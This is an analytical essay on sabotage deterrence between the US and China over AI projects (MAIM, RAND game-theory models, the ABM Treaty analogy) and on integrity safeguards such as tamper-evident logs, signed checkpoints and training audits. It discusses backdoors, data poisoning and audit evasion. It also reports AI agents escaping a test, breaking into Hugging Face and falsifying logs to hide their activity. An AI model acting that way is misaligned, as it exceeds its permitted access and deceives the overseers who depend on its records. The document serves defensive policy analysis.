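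Several critics worry that there is no obvious point at which to attack. *Refining MAIM*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), treats a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to respond as basic requirements of deterrence, and finds that MAIM in its current form does not meet them. A developer could hand over research to its models gradually, so that no single week looked much different from the one before.

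Hendrycks and Khoja answer that thousands of AI systems designing their successors without human help would be a clear enough red line, and that deterrence can work without precise red lines. As an example, they note that American generals have suggested a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no country has tested how destructive it would have to be. But Wildeford and Delaney use a similar American threat as evidence against MAIM. They argue that if China is afraid to disable the American power grid, it should also be afraid to disable a huge data centre, especially by attacking its power supply. The example is better evidence that ambiguous threats can deter cyberattacks than that threatening a cyberattack can deter AI development.

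Rehman and colleagues also doubt that a credible threat would be enough to deter a country. A country that stops its AI project in response loses the project, and it would lose roughly the same if it continued and the sabotage succeeded. Suppose that finishing the project is worth 100 to the country, stopping is worth nothing, and being sabotaged means a loss of 10 in wasted money and damage. If p is the chance of successful sabotage, continuing is worth 100(1 − p) − 10p on average. This is positive if p is below about 91 per cent, so the country should continue even if it expects to fail.

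To change this result, the threat would have to include further punishment, which risks war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival might choose safer research methods, or spend money on defences that it would otherwise have spent on AI. If it ignored every warning, others would at least know its intentions. These benefits are real but more modest than preventing any country from racing to superintelligence.

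### Whether the sabotage would work

Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are very vulnerable to sabotage because data centres are expensive, hard to bury given their size and heat, and dependent on fragile supply chains, and because most companies' security is lax. Wildeford and Delaney reply that developers can rebuild data centres, move training elsewhere or spread it over many sites, and that a sufficiently motivated military project might build underground. Hendrycks and Khoja may be right for now, and Wildeford and Delaney later, because most of these defences would take years to build.

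Developers might also replace lost chips quickly. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips triples every year, and an attack destroys 90% of it but leaves the factories and delivery routes intact. After t years, the stock is (3ᵗ − 0.9) times its size before the attack, so it recovers to that size in about seven months. A year after the attack, the country is about four months behind where it would otherwise have been. The real delay would probably be longer, because the country would also need new buildings and power supplies. But destroying chips once would not delay a determined country indefinitely. An attacker would have to destroy the factories too or keep attacking, and either would look very much like war.

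In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran used drones to damage Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The attacks showed that a government might target a private company's data centres, and that inexpensive weapons can destroy expensive computing equipment.

But the attack happened during a war that had already begun, so Iran had much less to lose by adding targets. A state trying to stop an AI project in peacetime would have to start the fighting itself. The sites were also within range of Iranian drones, whereas China would have to strike across the Pacific to hit a site in Texas. They were commercial cloud facilities, and there seems to be no public evidence that Iran was trying to hold back a frontier model. Iran also did not threaten to destroy the buildings unless the United States paused AI development. The strikes are good evidence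 that such sites are physically vulnerable in wartime, but they provide little evidence about whether a threat would make a government stop an AI project.

### Sabotage that the victim takes for an accident

Physical attacks make it clear that somebody has objected, but covert sabotage may not. Wildeford and Delaney worry that attacks involving AI could be hard to attribute. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can discourage a developer even if nobody ever identifies the saboteur.

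This is true, but the developer still has to know that sabotage is possible and likely. Engineers who blame a failed training run on bad data won't learn that they crossed anyone's red line. If the engineers fast16 targeted blamed their own design, as experts think they probably did, the malware may have delayed them but can't have deterred them.

Hendrycks and colleagues seem to want incompatible things from covert sabotage. They note that the unpredictability of training gives an attacker cover and limits the diplomatic damage. But they also want to make sure that nobody misreads an attack, and Hendrycks and Khoja hope that a rival will learn from early attacks that it has gone too far, which it can't do if it mistakes them for accidents.

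The saboteur could explain privately afterwards, but the victim might not believe a claim without proof. Proof would probably show how the saboteur got in, so the victim could close that route. American officials made a similar sacrifice with the code they said they had placed for Russia to find.

A general threat might deter better. If China announced that it would secretly sabotage any American attempt at a recursion, an American company would know that it might spend billions of dollars on a model and get a poor one, even if it could not recognise any particular attack. But the company would need a reason to believe the threat, and if China's sabotage always looked like bad luck, there would be no record of China having carried out such a threat.

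China might not have to carry out any sabotage. Delaney suggests that it could claim to have planted backdoors, whether or not it had, which might make the United States afraid to use its own models for military work. Because no test can yet rule out a well-made backdoor, even a false claim could have some effect. But false claims are so easy to make that other governments, criminals and pranksters would make them too, and the United States would probably learn to ignore most claims, including any that were true.

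### RAND's model of mutual sabotage

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study the race between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match humans across most kinds of mental work. The first version, published by RAND, is a single-round prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries choose once and cannot make a binding agreement. They would get the most economic growth if they cooperated, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium because each country does better by sabotaging the other, whether or not the other does the same.

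An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose each country's AI is worth 6 to it. A country loses 4 if it is sabotaged. If it sabotages the other, it gains 3 from setting back a rival but loses 1 in carrying out the sabotage. Each cell gives the American result and then the Chinese one.

| | China holds back | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States holds back** | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
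| **The United States sabotages** | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 8 by sabotaging and only 6 by holding back. If China sabotages, the United States gets 4 by sabotaging too and only 2 by holding back. China faces the same payoffs, so both sabotage and get 4, although each would get 6 if both held back.

More generally, let b be the benefit of setting back the rival, c what the saboteur loses by carrying out the sabotage, and d the damage to the victim. Sabotage is the better choice whenever b is greater than c, but when both countries sabotage, both end up worse off if d is greater than b − c. This result assumes that each country gains from the other's loss, that sabotage works and the saboteur loses little by it, and that neither can retaliate later. The United States would hold back if it cared only about its own growth, because b would then be zero, or if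 the risk of war raised c above 3.

This result does not refute MAIM. MAIM relies on a threat to sabotage only if the other country races, but in this game both countries choose at once, so neither can make its choice depend on the other's. The game is closer to the unregulated sabotage that MAIM's proponents expect if governments do nothing to organise it. An earlier game in a report that RAND publicised in December 2025 was also a prisoner's dilemma, but its players chose whether to speed up AGI development, not whether to sabotage it.

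Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each makes competition and instability worse. The result for repeated rounds is surprising, because repetition often helps players cooperate by letting them punish cheating later. One possible explanation is that sabotage is hard to tell from an accident. A separate calculation with the numbers above can illustrate this.

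Suppose China refrains from sabotage until it believes the United States has sabotaged it, then sabotages the United States in every later round. The United States values each round at 90 per cent of the one before. If China never mistakes an accident for sabotage, it needs to recognise only about 11 per cent of real sabotage to make restraint worthwhile for the United States. If China wrongly suspects sabotage in a share f of the rounds in which the United States did nothing, the share of real sabotage it must recognise rises to 2f + 0.11. When f is 10 per cent, China must recognise 31 per cent of real sabotage. If sabotage looks exactly like an accident, the United States gains nothing from restraint, because China is just as likely to punish it either way.

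Root's last extension includes dangers that both countries share, such as misuse or loss of control of AI, which could make cooperation possible. In the example, suppose that any sabotage also causes 3 of damage to each country, perhaps because developers respond by cutting corners on safety. A country that sabotages alone now gets 5, so it does better to hold back if the other does. But if the other is already sabotaging, it gets 1 by joining in and −1 by holding back. Shared danger can therefore make mutual restraint stable, but mutual sabotage remains stable too.

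### How likely governments are to act this way

Delaney has tried to estimate how likely something like MAIM is. He thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if only the United States has superintelligence. If so, he puts the chance that China attacks American AI development seriously enough to delay it by six months at 60 per cent, and the chance that the United States then backs down also at 60 per cent. Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent. Lowering or raising each by ten percentage points would change the result to 15 or 39 per cent respectively, so the estimate is best read as "possible but less likely than not".

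Governments' beliefs about AGI may affect deterrence as much as their weapons do. A RAND study quoted in the newsletter Import AI found that preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. MAIM's supporters need governments to believe much of this, because otherwise the threat of sabotage will not be credible. But if they persuade a government that then fails to agree on rules with its rival, they may make an attack more likely.

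In the AI strategy game Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and technology companies. *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (Axios, 2025) reports that governments in the game sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI when they think they are falling behind. The game is about the arrival of such AI, so its players probably take the possibility more seriously than most real leaders do. Mazarr sees little sign that Washington or Beijing currently expects a sudden strategic defeat, and their mild responses to past hacking suggest that neither is eager to fight over an intrusion.

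Mazarr would rather both governments promised not to attack each other's AI, and made their own systems harder to disable in case the promise fails. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience. A country that could survive sabotage would have less reason to panic when it found an intruder. But Hendrycks and Khoja might see some of these defences as preparation for a bid for dominance, because MAIM works only while each side's AI projects remain vulnerable to the other.

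## Ways to separate observation from damage

A developer can set up its systems so that a break-in leaves a clear record of what the intruder changed, even though it can't keep every intruder out. It needs no treaty or government permission to do this, but it has to do it before a break-in because it can't create the records afterward.

### Records a developer can keep

Banerjee and Aarne recommend versions of all the measures in this table.

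| Measure | What it could establish after a break-in | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident logs | Which files the intruder opened or changed, and when | The intruder controlled the machine that wrote the entries |
| Signed checkpoints | That the stored weights are the ones the developer saved | The intruder stole the signing key, or corrupted the training before the developer signed |
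| Records of data origin | Where each training example came from and who has altered it since | Someone had already poisoned the original source |
| Separate permissions to read and write | That an account able only to read changed nothing | The intruder also took over an account that could write |

Tamper-evident logs commonly include in each entry a fingerprint of the entry before it, so anyone who rewrites an old entry has to rewrite all the later ones too. If the company keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint where the intruder can't reach it, the rewritten log won't match that copy. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Logs also have to go back far enough. Google needed 19 months of records to find Linwei Ding's first uploads.

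Banerjee and Aarne suggest keeping training data on write-once drives, which accept new files but don't let anyone alter old ones, and requiring several people to approve changes to a dataset. These measures are meant to limit what even an administrator can change.

### When a theft is only a theft

Suppose an intruder got into a developer's storage on 10 March and the company noticed on 20 May. The company finds that the intruder copied the weights of its current product, which it had finished in February. The weights still match the fingerprint signed that month, and the intruder never reached the separate machine that held the signing key. The company has lost its secrets, and the thief can study the copy for weaknesses, but the model hasn't changed since its release. The company can keep selling it and tell the government that this was a theft.

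This could save a company the $200 million retraining bill in the earlier invented example and stop a hostile state from causing that expense on purpose.

Sabotage is harder to rule out in the checkpoints that the company saved between March and May, because the intruder may have interfered with training before the company signed them. Banerjee and Aarne point out that the weights change so often during training that there is no fixed fingerprint to compare them with. They would like developers to be able to repeat a training run exactly, so that an auditor could check it.

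Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original training, but an auditor could repeat parts of it. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of two bytes each and trains for 100,000 steps. Saving the weights after every step would take 200 petabytes. Saving them after every hundredth step would take 2 petabytes and divide the run into 1,000 segments. The auditor could start from one checkpoint, repeat the next hundred steps and check whether the result matched the following checkpoint.

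If the logs show that the intruder had write access during only 30 segments, repeating those would cost about 3 per cent of the original run, or $6 million for a $200 million model. Without reliable logs, the auditor would have to pick segments at random, and repeating 100 of them would have only a 10 per cent chance of finding a single altered one.

Repeating a segment of training to check for sabotage has two problems. Large training systems don't always add numbers in the same order, so repetitions of an untampered run can differ slightly, and an auditor who allows for that might miss a very subtle attack. If the data was poisoned, repeating the segment with the same data would reproduce the poison's effects, so the results would match and the training would appear sound.

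### Audits of the data and the model

Records of where training data came from help counter data poisoning because a company that discovers a bad source can use them to find every model trained on it. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record web addresses and dates, every filter they applied, and which model generated any synthetic text. The generating model matters because of subliminal learning, in which a model can pick up a trait from another model's apparently harmless text, provided both come from the same base model.

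Filters alone are unlikely to stop data poisoning. If a filter caught 99.9 per cent of poisoned documents, an attacker who needed 250 to get through would have to plant about 250,000. By Banerjee and Aarne's calculation, that would still be only about 0.0003 per cent of the training text for a very large model. A stricter filter also removes more good text, which makes the model worse.

Some researchers expect audits that examine a finished model's weights and internal activity to reveal more than audits that only ask it questions. Internal audits can often find backdoors that ordinary tests miss, although an attacker might design a backdoor to evade them too. These researchers recommend running both kinds of audit on every checkpoint.

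A company also needs to know how often its audits miss tampering, since the choice to retrain in the earlier example depended heavily on that rate. Banerjee and Aarne propose that American intelligence agencies test developers' security while private specialists try to poison their models. If the specialists secretly planted 20 backdoors and the company found all 20, it could be 95 per cent confident that it catches at least 86 per cent of backdoors like those. That figure would not cover kinds of backdoor that the specialists hadn't thought to plant, which a foreign intelligence service might use.

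All this slows engineers down, which is the main reason companies haven't adopted more of it. Banerjee and Aarne want the US standards agency, NIST, to write voluntary guidance on integrity, which would give developers a closer equivalent to RAND's security levels for theft. When nobody can confirm that a model is free of tampering, they recommend restricting what it may do and monitoring it while it runs. An agency could also buy models from several developers and use them to check one another.

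Good records won't always reduce tensions. They might prove sabotage that a company would otherwise have blamed on bad luck, and its government would be under pressure to respond. But the government would at least be responding to sabotage that had actually happened.

### The Rideout strategy

Even perfect records would not reassure a government that expected a rival's AI to overwhelm it. Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy addresses this fear by making the United States better able to withstand whatever a rival builds. In nuclear strategy, a country that can ride out an attack can still retaliate, so it doesn't have to fire at the first warning. Frelinger and Mueller want to make the American AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race to AGI or slow it down.

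Resilience could also reduce the incentive to sabotage. In the invented sabotage game, each country gained 3 from setting back the other and lost 1 in doing so. If better defences cut both the setback and the gain by more than two-thirds, the gain would be less than the loss of 1, and neither country would benefit from sabotaging the other.

The strategy's cost is in dispute. *ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* (2026), an anonymous blog critique, describes a plan with hardened and dispersed facilities, protection for key staff, a new agency to develop countermeasures and a new intelligence centre for AI. The blog quotes RAND as calling the plan "relatively low-cost". If the blog's summary is accurate, the critic is right to doubt that. Spare capacity alone could be expensive. If a country's stock of AI chips triples every year and it keeps a fifth of them idle as spares, it has only as many in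 use as it owned about two and a half months earlier. That is a large setback if the country's lead is only six months.

The critic's main objection is that perhaps no country could withstand a rival whose AI keeps improving itself. Hidden submarines work because a nuclear arsenal doesn't become a thousand times better in a month. If an AI project improved that fast, a country's backups and countermeasures might only delay its defeat. This objection is serious, and it means the strategy would do least to reassure the governments most tempted to strike first, because they are the ones that believe in a runaway lead. It matters much less if Mazarr is right that progress will be gradual.

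A different RAND study is more optimistic about resilience. It argues that a lasting advantage depends more on how a country uses its models than on how it develops them, and that companies, cities and individuals can all contribute, as they did in civil defence. But American resilience mostly reduces America's reasons to attack, so China would need resilience of its own to reduce its reasons.

### A promise not to tamper

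Mazarr's alternative to MAIM includes mutual restraint, which would require states to define what they are promising not to do. A ban on changing anything in a rival's network would rule out most spying, because spies create accounts, install tools and edit logs to hide themselves. Neither the United States nor China would probably accept that. They might agree not to alter specific things, such as model weights, training data, training code, backups and the cooling systems of data centres.

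A spy who altered a checkpoint would break such a promise, whatever the reason, but a spy who only copied one would not. Compliance would depend on what the intruder did, which good records can sometimes show, whereas the 2015 understanding on trade secrets depended on why a government stole something, which is hard to prove.

The two governments would still have to decide whether the promise covers pre-positioning. A ban on any access that could be used to alter a model would cover nearly every spy who gained administrator privileges. If the promise banned only the alteration, China could keep a hidden account in an American training system for years without breaking its word. The narrower ban is easier to check, but the broader one deals with more of what victims fear. Under either, a government that wanted to cheat would choose damage that looks like a failed experiment, so the promise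 would restrain crude sabotage better than subtle sabotage.

### What the ABM Treaty protected

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in 1972, when they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty to limit defences against nuclear missiles. Each wanted to check on the other, but neither would let inspectors in. In Article XII they agreed to rely on "national technical means of verification", mainly satellites. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites while they were being used lawfully for this purpose, and not to deliberately hide things from them. They also set up a commission to discuss anything that looked suspicious.

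The treaty did not prevent all cheating. In 1983 American satellites found a large, unfinished radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space, but admitted in 1989 that the radar broke the treaty. The satellites had found it long before it could be completed, and the two governments argued over its purpose for six years without either side attacking anything. The United States left the treaty in 2002 because it wanted to build missile defences, not because the rule about satellites had failed.

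A satellite can photograph a missile silo but can't damage it, so the Soviet Union could tolerate being watched. A hacker watching a training run may be able to delete it. Silos are also large, fixed and slow to build, whereas someone can copy a model in hours and run it in a building that looks like any other data centre. A photograph of a silo door reveals little about how to build a missile, while a close look at a training run may reveal how to build the model. Some contributors to Perry World House's collection conclude that traditional arms control is badly suited to AGI, and one alternative they suggest is an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

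The closest equivalent to a satellite would be an instrument that can measure a training run but can't change it. Banerjee and Aarne cite a proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit in which AI chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they are processing. The developer keeps a full account of the training, and inspectors later check samples of that account against the fingerprints. A fingerprint reveals practically nothing about the weights, so a company could hand over thousands of fingerprints without revealing its model.

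Such inspections could replace some of the spying that MAIM's critics worry about. A government that could check whether a rival had begun a dangerous project would have one less reason to break in, and a rule against interfering with the instruments would be clear. Both governments and the companies that own the models would have to agree. The inspectors would also have to find all the chips, including any in secret data centres.

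Inspectors might also spy. In January 1999 the *New York Times* reported, citing American officials, that American spies had worked undercover on United Nations weapons inspection teams in Iraq. That precedent would probably make China wary of letting American inspectors into Alibaba's data centres.

### The American-Chinese incident channel

The two governments have so far agreed to much less. On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' statements. The Americans said the next exchange would be "by November 2026", and the Chinese said it would be in November.

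Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. As of 17 November, the talks had not yet taken place, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

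Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen two days later. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The Czech news site iDNES.cz reported that Trump favoured at least minimal safeguards but said he and Xi had not discussed definitions. News reports up to 22 November did not confirm whether the formal exchange had taken place.

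Bessent reported one agreement from Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that neither side should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved". This could reduce the risk of software retaliating for an intrusion before anyone has investigated it, but it does not limit tampering with the other side's models.

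VOA asked several American specialists what the channel might be for. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely use would be responding to an AI agent that got into computers in the other country without permission. He said both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents. Kyle Chan expected the two sides to concentrate on serious harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shut down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

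The channel should work best for the kind of accident Triolo describes. Suppose a Chinese company's agents escape from a test and break into an American developer's systems. If Beijing calls quickly and supplies the agents' records, the Americans can compare them with their own, as Hugging Face and OpenAI eventually did. But OpenAI took about nine days to discover that the intruders were its own agents, and a government can't warn another about an incident it doesn't know about.

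Asking Beijing would be much less useful in the case of a real spying operation. Beijing would probably deny knowing about a hidden account, and the spies would learn from Washington's question that they had been found. A government might even pass off a failed operation as an accident by a runaway agent, so Washington should give little weight to an explanation without records it can check.

### Whether safer spying means more spying

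All these measures could lead governments to copy more models, if they know that copying one will never start a war. Nuclear strategists have long worried about a similar problem, called the stability–instability paradox, in which two countries that feel safe from nuclear war may be more willing to fight smaller wars.

The strength of the objection depends partly on how much the number of intrusions would rise. Suppose there are 100 serious intrusions a year and each has a 1 per cent chance of causing a dangerous confrontation, so one confrontation is expected every year. If clearer rules halve that chance, the expected number of confrontations falls unless intrusions at least double. At 200 intrusions a year, the risk of confrontation would be the same as before, and the companies would have twice as many thefts to deal with.

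Spying seems unlikely to double for this reason. The mild American response to SolarWinds suggests that spies already have little to fear from escalation. They are probably limited more by a shortage of skilled people and good ways to break in. A promise not to tamper also wouldn't make theft legal, so the United States could still punish it.

The objection is stronger if developers treat the rules as a substitute for security. A company that can prove its model is intact may worry less about losing a copy, although a theft can still wipe out much of its lead. Write-once storage and signed checkpoints don't prevent theft, so governments could reduce this danger by spending first on measures that make theft harder as well as tampering easier to detect, such as giving fewer people access to the weights.
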